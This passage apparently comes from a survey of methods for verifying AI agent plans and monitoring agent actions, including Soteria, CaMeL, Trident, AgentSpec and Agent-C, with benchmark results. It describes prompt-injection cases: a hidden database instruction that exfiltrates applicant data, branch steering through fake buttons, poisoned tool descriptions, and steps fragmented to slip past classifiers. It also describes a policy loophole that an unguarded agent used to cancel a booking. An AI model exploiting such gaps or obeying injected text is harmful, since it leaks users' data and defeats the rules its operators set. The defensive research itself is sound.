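∀*c*:Refund ∃*c*′:GetReservation (*c*′.result ⇝ *c*.amount ∧ *c*′.reservation = *c*.reservation)

The arrow ⇝ means that the first value contributed to the second. When a variable receives a tool's result, the verifier tags it with the tool's name. If the plan computes a new value *v* from other variables, *v* gets all of their tags:

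prov(*v*) = union of prov(*w*) for every variable *w* in the expression

A constant has no tags, so a refund of "$900" that the model simply typed into the plan would fail.

The arrow doesn't guarantee the correct amount, though, because ten times the ticket price still derives from the reservation. The tags also identify only the tool, not the particular call. If the agent looks up a $100 reservation and a $900 one, the plan could refund $900 for the cheaper trip, because both prices carry the same tag and the agent did look up the cheaper reservation. A rule that compares the amounts directly would catch both mistakes, and the 24 airline rules use such comparisons.

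Long plans are harder to verify, so Soteria lets a plan call smaller *sub-plans* that Dafny has already verified. Each has a contract like a tool's, and the larger plan needs only to satisfy that contract. In tests on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, sub-plans reduced the median plan from 11 states to 8. With sub-plans, 65 of 68 planning attempts produced a verified plan, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

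### From a proved plan to a real run

Soteria has a strict mode that holds the agent to the proved plan by blocking any call the plan doesn't allow at that point. This also limits how much the agent can help. If a customer asks to cancel one reservation and see the details of another, strict mode blocks the lookup for the second reservation unless the plan includes it.

He and colleagues used a more flexible mode in their experiments, in which the agent sees the plan as a simplified flowchart but may choose other tools. If the planner runs out of retries, the agent can still work from a partly proved plan, with the unproved rules listed as warnings in its instructions. A runtime monitor called SpecMonitor then enforces the rules.

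Before each call, the monitor adds the proposed action to the trace so far and tests the relevant rules. If the agent tries to cancel without checking whether any flights have already been flown, the monitor blocks the call and reports the missing check. The test is quick because the monitor compares actual values and doesn't need a solver. But some rules depend on a call's result, so the monitor can't fully test them until the tool has acted.

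Rules about what must happen *later* are harder to enforce this way. One rule for file work requires the agent to read every file back after writing it:

∀*c*:WriteFile ∃*c*′:ReadFile (*c* ≺ *c*′ ∧ *c*′.path = *c*.path)

The requirement to read a file after writing it is a liveness property, since an agent that hasn't read the file yet might still do so. In one task, Gemini 3 Flash without a guardrail made two calls, one to list some experiment results and one to write the answer to a file, and then stopped. A monitor couldn't have blocked either call for the missing read, and it checks for unfinished obligations only when the task ends. The plan verifier can detect the problem before the plan runs, because it checks that every path with a write also has a later read.

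For strict mode, the guarantee is a conditional:

(tools obey their contracts) ∧ (values from the model meet their conditions) ∧ (the agent follows the plan to an ending) ⇒ the trace satisfies every proved rule

The verifier also requires a plan without cycles, and a proof may not finish within the limit of 10 seconds per state. If a tool returns something its contract rules out, Soteria aborts the run. If that happens after a write but before the read that would check it, the file stays unchecked, so the guarantee about later actions doesn't cover runs that end early.

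In the flexible mode, no call goes ahead if the facts already available show that it would break a rule, provided that every call goes through the monitor and the trace records inputs and results accurately. This protection doesn't depend on the plan being right.

### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on three benchmarks. Two come from *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), where an agent handles customer service requests under a written policy and a second language model plays the customer. One has 50 airline tasks and the other has 114 retail tasks. The third, Toolathlon, has long tasks involving files, terminals and documents. The experiment used 43 of its 108 tasks.

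GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each attempted every task once. The comparison methods were an agent with no guardrail, a guardrail that uses a language model to judge each call, and two systems that check rules while the agent runs. In the table, "completed" means the benchmark accepted the result, and "success" means the agent also broke none of the formal rules.

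| Benchmark and model | No guardrail: completed | No guardrail: success | Best comparison method: success | Soteria: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0% | 34.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Airline, Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 62.0% |
| Airline, Haiku 4.5 | 58.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| Airline, Opus 4.6 | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail, GPT-5.4-mini | 27.2% | 20.2% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
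| Retail, Gemini 3 Flash | 37.7% | 34.2% | 38.6% | 45.6% |
| Retail, Haiku 4.5 | 38.6% | 31.6% | 31.6% | 56.1% |
| Retail, Opus 4.6 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon, GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 16.3% |
| Toolathlon, Haiku 4.5 | 16.3% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| Toolathlon, Opus 4.6 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

Soteria had 100 per cent conformance in all twelve rows, so its completion and success rates are the same. Conformance without a guardrail ranged from 41.9 to 90.4 per cent, and no comparison method exceeded 93.0 per cent.

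The largest gain is for Opus 4.6 on retail tasks, and much of it seems to come from the plan's instructions. Without a plan, Opus called the expected tool in only 57 per cent of the tasks that required a change to an order, and it transferred 23 tasks to a human. In one of those 23, it found the customer, the order and the product over 11 calls, then transferred the task without making the exchange. With a plan that named the next action, it completed the exchange, also in 11 calls.

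On Toolathlon, two of the models completed fewer tasks with Soteria. Opus fell from 13 to 8 and Haiku from 7 to 4. Their success rates rose only because most of the tasks they completed without Soteria had broken a rule. Many of these rules describe careful working habits, such as listing a folder before writing to it. A user who cares only about getting a correct file could reasonably prefer Opus without Soteria.

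Costs also varied by type of task. On the airline and retail benchmarks, Soteria cost between 1.7 and 6.7 times as much as an unguarded agent because it writes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. With Opus, the cost of an airline task rose from about 32 cents to 80. Planning added a median of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per turn on the airline tasks, depending on the model. A Toolathlon task needs only one plan, and Soteria cost less than the unguarded agent with every model. With Opus, the cost fell from 97 cents to 43.

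Soteria's lead in success is less certain than its lead in conformance. On the airline benchmark, each task counts for two percentage points. He and colleagues repeated the airline tests five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning retries instead of eight. Soteria averaged 50.8 per cent success and AgentSpec, one of the runtime rule checkers, averaged 48.0 per cent, with overlapping confidence intervals. But Soteria had no violations in any of the five runs, while AgentSpec's conformance averaged 91.2 per cent.

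### How much the proof contributed

To find out which parts of the system mattered, He and colleagues added them one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: success | GPT-5.4-mini: conformance | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Gemini 3 Flash: conformance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 44% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| Verification added | 46% | 80% | 32% | 56% |
| Sub-plans added | 50% | 80% | 38% | 58% |
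| Monitor added | 60% | 100% | 62% | 100% |

Verification increased the number of conforming tasks, out of 50, by three for GPT-5.4-mini and by one for Gemini. Differences that small in a single run could be due to chance. Adding the monitor increased the number by another 10 for GPT-5.4-mini and another 21 for Gemini.

This makes sense because, in every row but the last, nothing forced the agent to follow the flowchart, so its trace could break the rules even when the proof about the plan was correct. Strict mode would have been a better test of what the proof can do. The table also has no row for the monitor without a plan, so it is unclear how much success was possible with the monitor alone.

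Even an unverified plan seemed to help agents finish tasks, though the improvement was only three tasks for each model. GPT-5.4-mini completed 54 per cent of the airline tasks with an unverified plan, up from 48 per cent with no guardrail, and Gemini completed 58 per cent, up from 52.

### What 100 per cent conformance measures

The monitor blocks calls that break the 98 formal rules, and the conformance score counts violations of the same rules. A perfect score therefore shows that the monitor enforced the rules, but it is little evidence that they capture the written policy. He and colleagues also corrected some wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing the results, so they hadn't settled all the rules in advance.

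Comparing the airline rules with the policy printed by Barres and colleagues reveals several gaps:

| Written policy | Formal rule | What the formal rules allow |
|---|---|---|
| An insured customer may cancel only for a reason that the insurance covers | The customer has insurance | Cancelling because of a change of plans |
| Compensation is $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one | The amount is $100 or $50 per passenger | Paying a family of four $400 for a delay instead of $200 |
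| The customer must explicitly confirm any change to a booking | None | Changing a flight without asking |
| A reservation has at most five passengers | None | Booking for six |

The printed formulas are abbreviated, so the code may be stricter in places, and the airline's own software may reject some of these actions. Still, the plain-English version of the cancellation rule also mentions only insurance. The example plan checks for a health or weather reason, but a plan without that check would also pass verification.

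The benchmark's scoring can also miss these errors because it depends mainly on the final state of the database. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports an audit of 1,368 retail runs, including two in which the agent changed an address without confirmation and still received full marks. An agent can therefore score well on both completion and conformance without asking the customer to confirm.

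In other places, the formal rules are stricter than the policy. The policy bars an agent from cancelling a trip if the customer has flown part of it, but it doesn't require the agent to check this with a particular tool. An agent could read the dates in the reservation, see that every flight is still in the future and cancel correctly, yet Soteria's rules would count this as a violation. Another rule requires an agent that has looked up a reservation to run the flown-flights check before transferring the customer to a human, a step that isn't in the policy. Some of the violations by unguarded agents may therefore be harmless departures from the procedure in Soteria's rules.

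Sometimes the policy has no single correct translation. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found 15 ambiguities in the airline policy, which affected seven of the 50 tasks. One is whether "within the last 24 hrs" includes a booking made exactly 24 hours ago. Soteria's formula includes it, so the proof holds for that reading.

A more serious ambiguity is whether a "business flight" must have been business class when the customer booked it. In one task, GPT-5.4-mini without a guardrail upgraded a reservation to business class in order to cancel it. He et al. call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit, while Cao lists the question as unresolved. Soteria's formula requires an earlier lookup that shows business class, so an agent could satisfy it by upgrading the reservation, looking it up again, running the flown-flights check and then canceling.

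The completion scores have a similar weakness, because each task has one expected outcome even where the policy supports several. A later version of the benchmark, τ³-bench, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven that Cao had identified. It revised customers' instructions and expected answers but left the ambiguous policy unchanged.

### The customer's own request

None of Soteria's airline rules refers to what a particular customer asked for. Suppose a customer wants to cancel reservation RES123 and the model writes RES132 into the plan by mistake. If she booked RES132 20 hours ago and hasn't flown any of it, the repaired plan passes every check. As printed, the cancellation rules don't require the reservation to be hers, although the retail rules have this requirement for orders. In the experiments, the benchmark would detect the mistake by comparing the database with the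 expected result, but a real airline has no expected result to compare against.

The office manager paying her invoices would have the same problem. Her company could write a permanent rule about approved suppliers, but somebody would have to translate her $5,000 limit into a rule for this one request, with all the difficulties that involves. A limit on the total is also awkward to express, because He and colleagues provide ways to compare calls, put them in order and trace their inputs, but don't list a way to add up amounts across a whole trace.

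Their gift-card rule has the same gap as a per-payment limit. It requires each gift-card payment in a booking to be no larger than the balance from an earlier lookup. If the card holds $100, an agent could look up the balance once and then charge $80 to the card for each of two bookings. Each payment satisfies the rule, but together they exceed the balance by $60, and only the airline's payment system could stop the second.

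## Other ways to check a whole plan

Soteria needs a plan in its own format and rules that people have reviewed. Other systems check English plans, reusable workflows or short programs, and a pass means something different for each method:

| Method | Input | What the software works out | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | A graph of states and a formula in temporal logic | Whether any path through the graph breaks the formula | No path in the graph breaks the formula |
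| Proof assistant | A workflow whose steps have preconditions and postconditions | Whether earlier steps supply what each step needs | The steps fit together, provided each one does its job |
| Program with tracked data | A program based only on the user's request | Where each value came from as the program runs | Outside text can't add a tool call to the program |
| Language model as judge | A plan, with the user's request or a company policy | A verdict on the plan | The judge found no problem |

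### Model checking

Ramani and colleagues use a language model to translate a plan from English into a graph of states for the model checker NuSMV. Each fact becomes a true-or-false variable, each action becomes a transition with a precondition, and a variable called *stage* keeps the actions in order. The language model also writes the goal as a formula, F(goal), where F means "eventually".

NuSMV then searches for a run that breaks the formula. For runs of *k* steps, it builds one long condition:

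Init(*s*₀) ∧ Trans(*s*₀, *s*₁) ∧ … ∧ Trans(*s*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ) ∧ ¬Prop(*s*₀, …, *s*ₖ)

A solver looks for states *s*₀ to *s*ₖ that make the whole condition true. If it finds them, they form a counterexample.

The test used PlanBench, a set of planning problems, simplified so that the only task was to judge whether each plan was valid. Ramani and colleagues also asked the language models to judge the plans directly, without NuSMV. Precision (*P*) is the share of plans rated valid that were valid, recall (*R*) is the share of valid plans that were rated valid, and F1 combines the two as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

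| Model and method | No usable answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, translation and NuSMV | 34.6% | 59.2% | 45.5% | 51.5% |
| GPT-4o, direct judgement | 0% | 97.0% | 68.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5, translation and NuSMV | 6.9% | 99.4% | 93.3% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5, direct judgement | 0% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The 96.3 per cent score measures translation and checking together. NuSMV reliably checks the graph it receives, so the errors almost certainly come from the translation. But the score doesn't measure translation accuracy, because a wrong graph can still give the right verdict. For example, if the language model leaves out a precondition that the plan happens to meet, the plan still correctly passes. The score also excludes the 6.9 per cent of cases with no usable answer. Counting those as mistakes would lower GPT-5's accuracy from 95.9 to about 89 per cent.

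GPT-5 did better without the model checker and took about a third of the time. The version with the model checker also produces a graph and a formula, which are useful only if an engineer inspects them.

AgentProof, a tool in the survey by Dantas and colleagues, checks the graph of an agent's workflow, so it doesn't need to translate a plan from English. It turns each policy into a small state machine that processes actions one at a time. For the rule "a supplier check always comes before a payment", the machine could have three states: *unchecked*, *checked* and *violated*. AgentProof explores the paths through the workflow while tracking the machine's state. If no path leads to *violated*, the workflow obeys the policy.

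VeriPlan, the tool from the 12-person user study, relies on templates, which Ramani and colleagues avoid. The study measured satisfaction and plan quality, so it has no error rate to compare with the PlanBench scores.

### Proving that a workflow fits together

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks workflows, which are reusable instructions for a type of task, such as fixing a bug. It uses Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

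The system begins with the structure of the workflow. For example, no step may read a variable that isn't an initial input or the output of an earlier step. A language model then gives each step a precondition and a postcondition, based on its English instructions, and Lean checks that earlier steps establish every precondition. The proof depends on an assumption called *LLMExec*:

∀*s* ∀Π (Π ⊨ pre(*s*) ⇒ ∃Π′ (Π′ = LLM(*s*, Π) ∧ Π′ ⊨ post(*s*)))

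Here Π is the set of facts established before step *s*, and Π′ is the set afterwards. The formula means that if a step has everything it needs, the language model can produce the result the step is meant to deliver. This assumes away much of the difficulty. For example, if the postcondition of a "verify the fix" step is that the fix works, the proof assumes the model succeeds at that step. The formula also means only that a good result is possible, not that every run produces one.

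The proof can still find real mistakes. In one bug-fixing workflow, each instruction looked reasonable alone, but every step ran without the conversation history, and the verification step needed details of the fix from an earlier step. Of 40 workflows for answering questions about research papers, 21 failed the full check. When Wang and colleagues removed the rules that apply across the whole workflow, only 8 failed, so the other 13 had problems that only those rules could catch.

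After a run, the system compares the trace with the conditions to find the step that went wrong. Lean checks the precise conditions, Python programs test, for example, whether a web link works, and a language model evaluates conditions written only in English.

Wang and colleagues tested whether passing the check predicts success. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write workflows, then randomly chose three that passed and three that failed. Five other models ran the six workflows on 50 hard software problems and 100 multiple-choice questions about AI papers.

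| Task | Workflows that passed | Workflows that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Software problems | 58.3% solved | 43.5% solved |
| Questions about papers | 36.6% correct | 27.5% correct |

The differences are large, but each group had only three workflows, so one unusually good or bad workflow could have a big effect. The workflows that passed also tended to have better retry loops and more precise variables, so passing may partly reflect generally careful writing. Even when the steps fitted together, the models didn't always carry them out successfully, and agents with a verified workflow still failed more than 40 per cent of the software problems.

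An extension called LeanEvolve rewrites a workflow after a failed run and tries the same problem again. It raised the average on the software problems by 7.5 percentage points, to 65.7 per cent. Some of that gain may come simply from having a second attempt with the error messages from the first.

### Plans as programs

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind released in 2025, turns the plan into a program before the agent reads any untrusted data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A *privileged* language model sees the user's request and writes the program in a restricted form of Python. A *quarantined* model reads emails, web pages and other outside text, but it can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program and stores the quarantined model's answers in variables whose contents the privileged model never sees.

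Suppose a user wants to tell Bob about a meeting at 3pm. The program has three steps:

1. Read the messages in the "general" channel.
2. Ask the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in those messages.
3. Send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.

If one of the messages contains a hidden instruction to delete files, the instruction can't add a fourth step to the plan. But a malicious message could still cause the quarantined model to return an attacker's address in step 2. The interpreter therefore labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks these labels and can block the call, for example if the recipient's address came from an untrusted message.

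*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) calls the protection against extra steps *control-flow integrity*. Only trusted information determines the program, and untrusted data can only influence which of its existing branches the agent takes. This guarantees that the plan came from trusted information, but not that the privileged model understood the request.

#### Checking the program before it runs

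CaMeL applies its policies one call at a time, while the program is running. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, turns the program into a graph of states and checks it first. A value that the program computes from several others gets the label of the least trusted one. For the message to Bob, a rule might be:

AG(call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted)

AG means "always, on every path". The rule fails at step 3, and the privileged model receives the failing path and tries to repair the program. The graph ignores the conditions on branches and loops, so the checker treats every branch as possible. The checker therefore won't miss a violation on a branch, but it can reject a safe program because of a path that could never occur.

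Nikolaou and colleagues compared CaMeL and CaMeLoT on the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 and included no attacks. CaMeL completed 49 tasks and CaMeLoT completed 51. Both systems blocked the same 17 tasks, and on another 22, both allowed a program that didn't do what the user wanted.

CaMeLoT's advantage is in checking rules about the whole plan, such as "every incident ticket must eventually be resolved or passed on". It caught all seven faulty plans in a test involving a computer security team, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result confirms that the extra logic works but doesn't show how often such faults occur.

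CaMeLoT can also take requirements from the user's request. The language model chooses from ten types of requirement, such as "*A* must come before *B*", and ordinary code writes the formula. This produced exactly the right set of required actions for 85 of the 97 tasks. The conditions attached to those actions are harder to capture. For example, one user asks the agent to check recent transactions and change the password if anything looks suspicious. The resulting formula requires only that a password change remain possible after the check, so a program that changes the password every time would also satisfy it.

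#### Several agents, and agents that click

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to send the information to an outside email address as well. The coordinating agent included the summary in its instructions to the notification agent. That agent's privileged model treated the hidden instruction as part of a trusted request and wrote a program that sent the data to both Julie and the outside address.

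Multi-CaMeL keeps instructions and data separate when agents communicate. In its developers' tests, which used five models and 949 attack cases per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent had its own CaMeL, and zero with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without protection, so these attacks may be too weak to test the newest models.

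Protecting each agent with its own CaMeL lowered the success rate on 112 industrial maintenance tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points across all five models, but by less than one point for the strongest two.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The program contains many branches for what might appear on the screen. An attacker can't add a branch but can display a fake button that makes the agent take a dangerous one, an attack called *branch steering*. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a later system that limits, before the run, the tools and websites available in each branch. If a branch depends on something that only untrusted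 content can establish, the system asks the user to clarify before it settles on a plan.

### Language models as judges

Sometimes a plan breaks a company policy that nobody has translated into logic. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, in *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, describe a request to give board members live customer account figures on their personal devices. The agent plans three steps:

1. Extract the customer records.
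2. Reformat them for a reporting tool.
3. Publish them to an external workspace that updates automatically.

Each of the three steps is routine office work, and the safety classifiers that screened them one at a time passed them all. Together, the steps publish personal data outside the company without the approval its policy requires.

The *Compositional Intent Verifier* is a language model, Mistral-7B, that reads the whole plan before any step runs. It returns "safe", "unsafe" or "uncertain", and if it returns "unsafe", it must quote the policy clause the plan violates. It rated this plan unsafe with a probability of 0.96. A separate program applies four fixed rules, one of which checks for a large data extraction followed by a step with an external destination.

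Ahad and colleagues report that the verifier and the fixed rules together detected all 10 confirmed attacks. However, they count an attack as confirmed only if the verifier's verdict was "unsafe", so the verifier could not have missed any. Its results on all 14 plans in the test are more informative. It flagged 10 and gave an uncertain verdict on the other four. The fixed rules, which don't depend on the verifier's verdict, caught 9 of the 10 confirmed attacks.

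The verifier also approved all eight harmless plans in the test, but a verifier that wrongly flagged one harmless plan in five would still have about a 17 per cent chance of approving all eight. Ahad and colleagues suggest automatically rejecting plans that score above 0.85 and sending borderline cases to a person. Only four of the ten attacks scored that high, so people would have had to review the other six.

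It is also unclear how many of these plans needed a check of the whole. Another language model compared individual steps with the policy, and in 12 of the 14 plans it gave at least one step a score of 4 out of 5 for concern. A better judge of single steps might have caught many of these plans. It still couldn't catch a violation that exists only in the combination of steps, such as two payments that are acceptable individually but together exceed a shared budget.

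#### Comparing the plan with the request

*IntentGuard* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different threat, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. Agents often choose tools by reading descriptions that outsiders wrote. In the paper's system, VISTA, a second language model reviews the finished plan. For each step, this model receives only the user's request, the chosen tool with its server name and description, and the inputs to the call. A malicious description of some other tool therefore can't influence the review, but one attached to the chosen tool still could.

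The judge asks whether the tool suits the request and where each input came from. An input is legitimate if the user stated it or if it is the tool's default value. The plan passes only if every step does:

*V*(*q*, *T*) = 1 ⇔ ∀*i* *V*step(*q*, *a*ᵢ) = 1

Here *q* is the request, *T* is the plan and *a*ᵢ is step *i*. Cheng and colleagues tested VISTA on seven datasets drawn from 7,967 agent responses. It outperformed all four comparison methods on every dataset, with accuracy of 96.0 to 99.5 per cent and F1 of 95.0 to 97.9 per cent. A check took about seven seconds.

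VISTA reviews a complete plan but doesn't check whether the steps are acceptable together. If the manager asks the agent to pay $3,000 to the printer and $2,500 to the caterer without exceeding $5,000, each payment matches an amount in her request, but the total of $5,500 exceeds her limit. The rule about inputs is also a problem for her original request, which doesn't name the amounts. The agent has to read them from the invoices, and VISTA's definition treats any value from such a source as illegitimate.

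The Compositional Intent Verifier and VISTA are classifiers, so their scores measure how often they were right on a set of examples. Unlike a proof, a classifier with 99 per cent accuracy cannot guarantee that its verdict on the next plan is correct, and an error is more likely if an attacker has searched for wording that it gets wrong. But a classifier can apply a rule written in plain English, while a proof requires somebody to formalise the rule first.

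### When the plan has to change

All these methods work best when the agent can decide what to do before it starts, which many tasks don't allow. *Trident* (2026) gives the example of a manager, Jane, who forwards a caterer's email with an invoice and several requests about a company event. The user tells the agent to handle the requests, pay from the team account and let Jane know when it has finished. The agent can't write a complete plan until it has read the email.

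*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. High scores on that benchmark are therefore weak evidence of how well a fixed plan works when something unexpected happens. AgentDyn's own 60 tasks all require replanning and include helpful instructions from outside sources, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. Agents protected by CaMeL or other defences that depend on an initial plan completed far fewer of these tasks than unprotected agents.

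Peters-Gill and colleagues likewise traced most of CaMeL's failed tasks to finalizing the program too early. In some cases, an agent requested data from one period and received data from another. The program continued with the wrong data because the privileged model had finished writing it before the data arrived.

Adding branches helps with problems that the planner can predict. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that has to plot last week's sales using data from a billing service. If the service has changed, the agent may need to read new documentation, use a different address and rewrite the code that interprets the results. A planner would struggle to prepare branches for every possible change, and the paper argues that branching plans alone are not a complete solution.

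#### What happens to the earlier proof

A proof about one plan doesn't apply to its replacement, so a verifier has to check the new plan together with the actions the agent has already taken. Suppose a verifier proves that a plan spends at most $5,000. The agent pays the printer $3,000, then receives an unexpected message and writes a new plan to pay the caterer $2,500. The new plan passes when checked by itself, because it spends less than $5,000. Both proofs are correct, but the agent spends $5,500 in total.

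The new proof has to include the trace so far. If *h* is that trace and φ is the rule, the verifier must show that

*h* · *t* ⊨ φ for every continuation *t* that the new plan allows

where *h* · *t* means *h* followed by *t*. For the budget, this becomes 3,000 + Σ amount(*t*) ≤ 5,000, which rules out paying the caterer.

Unfinished duties carry over in the same way. If the old plan opened an incident ticket to be closed later, the new plan must still close it. A verifier that starts with an empty history would have no record of the ticket. Sometimes no new plan can pass, for example when the agent opened the ticket before discovering that the tools for closing it and passing it on are both unavailable.

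Replanning creates another problem for CaMeL, whose guarantee depends on the privileged model writing the program without seeing untrusted text. If that model reads the caterer's email and then writes a second program, the email can influence which tool calls that program contains.

#### Limiting what the planner learns

*Trident* allows replanning but limits how much outside text, such as an email, can affect it. A planning model chooses the actions without reading the email. It sends questions to a data model, which reads the email but has no permissions. The planner can see an answer only if it comes from a fixed list of options, and a monitor counts the bits of information in each answer. The answer to a yes-or-no question such as "Does the email contain an invoice?" counts as one bit, and the answer to a question with eight options counts as three.

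The answers count against a budget β. An attacker could also send signals by making a query fail or by triggering a blocked call, and these count against a second budget, σ. If the user's input and the models' random choices stay the same, then:

number of traces an attacker can choose between ≤ 2^(β+σ)

With β = 4 and σ = 2, an attacker can cause at most 64 different outcomes. The proof, which has been checked in Lean, doesn't require any of the language models to behave correctly, but it assumes that the tools work as specified and that the administrator has correctly identified the trusted sources.

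The bound limits the number of outcomes, not the harm in each one. A separate set of rules limits what the agent can do. In the caterer example, the agent may make one payment of up to $5,000, and the account number must come from the company's supplier records, so an attacker can't redirect the money to a new account. But no trusted record contains the amount owed, so a false invoice for $4,900 would still be within the limit.

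On a new benchmark of 45 tasks that depend on outside data, *Trident* completed between 54 and 74 per cent while under attack, depending on the model. On average, it completed more than the other defences tested, including CaMeL. No attack in the tests succeeded when a person could review uncertain actions. But when a request is as open-ended as "Do what Jane's email says", no policy can always distinguish what the user wants from what an attacker has added to the email.

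## Checking actions while the agent runs

When an agent changes its plan partway through a task, a *runtime monitor* can still check each action just before it happens. It handles every proposed call in the same way:

1. It intercepts the call before the tool receives it.
2. It adds the call to the end of the trace so far.
3. It tests the rules on this longer trace.
4. It allows the call, blocks it or asks a person.

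When the monitor blocks a call, it usually reports which rule the call broke, and the agent can propose something else. The monitor tests only the call and the trace, so it works the same way whether the agent misread the request or followed an injected instruction. For the same reason, it can't detect that a call isn't what the user wanted unless the call breaks a rule.

Soteria's monitor works like this. Three other systems use different kinds of rules:

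| System | What a rule describes | When the monitor intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | An event and a condition | The event occurs and the condition is true |
| Agent-C | The order of calls and the data in them | No continuation of the trace could obey the rule |
| ProbGuard | An unsafe state | The estimated chance of avoiding that state is too low |

### AgentSpec: triggers and conditions

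Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language for writing rules. In their example, a user often sends money to a son called Bob, but might one day have a colleague with the same name. This rule covers the risk:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so a transfer to anyone outside the family needs the user's approval. Other rules can stop the agent, prompt the model to reconsider or run a particular action. The condition *is_to_family_member* is an ordinary function that a programmer has to write. If it compares only first names, the transfer to the colleague goes through without the user's approval.

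Wang and colleagues tested the rules on a coding agent by giving it 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In two categories, the agent's programs didn't contain the flaw that the instruction asked for. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91 per cent. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless, so a real user would have to deal with some false alarms. They had written the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the rules would probably do worse on unfamiliar risks.

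On simulated household tasks, the rules stopped every hazardous task and reduced the share of safe tasks completed from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. Checking a rule took a few milliseconds.

Rules written by OpenAI's language model o1 caught 87 per cent of the risky code. Some were too narrow and protected only the system files named in the examples. One was so broad that it banned the household robot from pouring anything, including water onto a houseplant.

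### Agent-C: rules about order

AgentSpec leaves the order of actions to the functions that programmers write. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, whose rule language has *Before* and *After* built in. One of its rules forbids a shop's agent to open an order until it has looked up the customer by email and confirmed that the order belongs to them. Leaving out the checks that the customer and the order exist, the rule is:

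∀*c*:GetOrder ∃*c*′:FindUser (*c*′ ≺ *c* ∧ *c*′.result = owner(*c*.order))

The monitor reads *owner* from the shop's database, so the agent can't supply its own answer.

Before each call *a*, an SMT solver tests whether the agent could still finish in a way that obeys the rules. With *h* for the trace so far and φ for the rules, the condition is:

*h* · *a* · *t* ⊨ φ for at least one continuation *t*

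If the agent tries to open the order before doing the lookup, no continuation can satisfy the rule, so the monitor blocks the call. A proof about a new plan has to cover every continuation the plan allows. Without a plan, a monitor can't require every continuation to comply, because almost any trace has some continuation that breaks a rule.

Because of this weaker condition, Agent-C can't enforce *After* rules, a limit it shares with Soteria's monitor. If an agent tries to finish while a file it should have closed is still open, Agent-C reports an error but can't make the agent close the file. Agent-C's soundness theorem therefore covers only runs that end normally.

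Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark used to test Soteria. Conformance was 100 per cent with all five models. The researchers also wrote 17 retail tasks in which the user tries to talk the agent into breaking the policy, for example by sending a refund to a different account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful action in 29 per cent of these tasks without a guardrail and in none of them with Agent-C.

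The monitor can also help a model choose its next call. If the model's weights are open, Agent-C discards a forbidden call as the model writes it and makes the model choose again from that point. With closed models, Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt. For the small open model Qwen3-8B, the first method raised the share of retail tasks completed within the rules from 36.5 to 42.1 per cent.

### ProbGuard: predicting a violation

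Some dangers build up gradually. If a household robot leaves the kitchen with the stove on, it has done no harm yet, but the risk grows the longer it stays away. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) is designed to intervene before the agent breaks a rule.

Their software first records earlier runs and reduces each moment to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of facts is a state. The software then counts how often one state follows another and estimates the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j*:

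*P*(*j* | *i*) = (*n*ᵢⱼ + 1) ÷ (*n*ᵢ + *k*ᵢ)

Here *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from *i* to *j*, *n*ᵢ is the total number of recorded moves from *i*, and *k*ᵢ is the number of states that can follow *i*. Adding 1 gives possible moves that haven't happened yet a nonzero probability.

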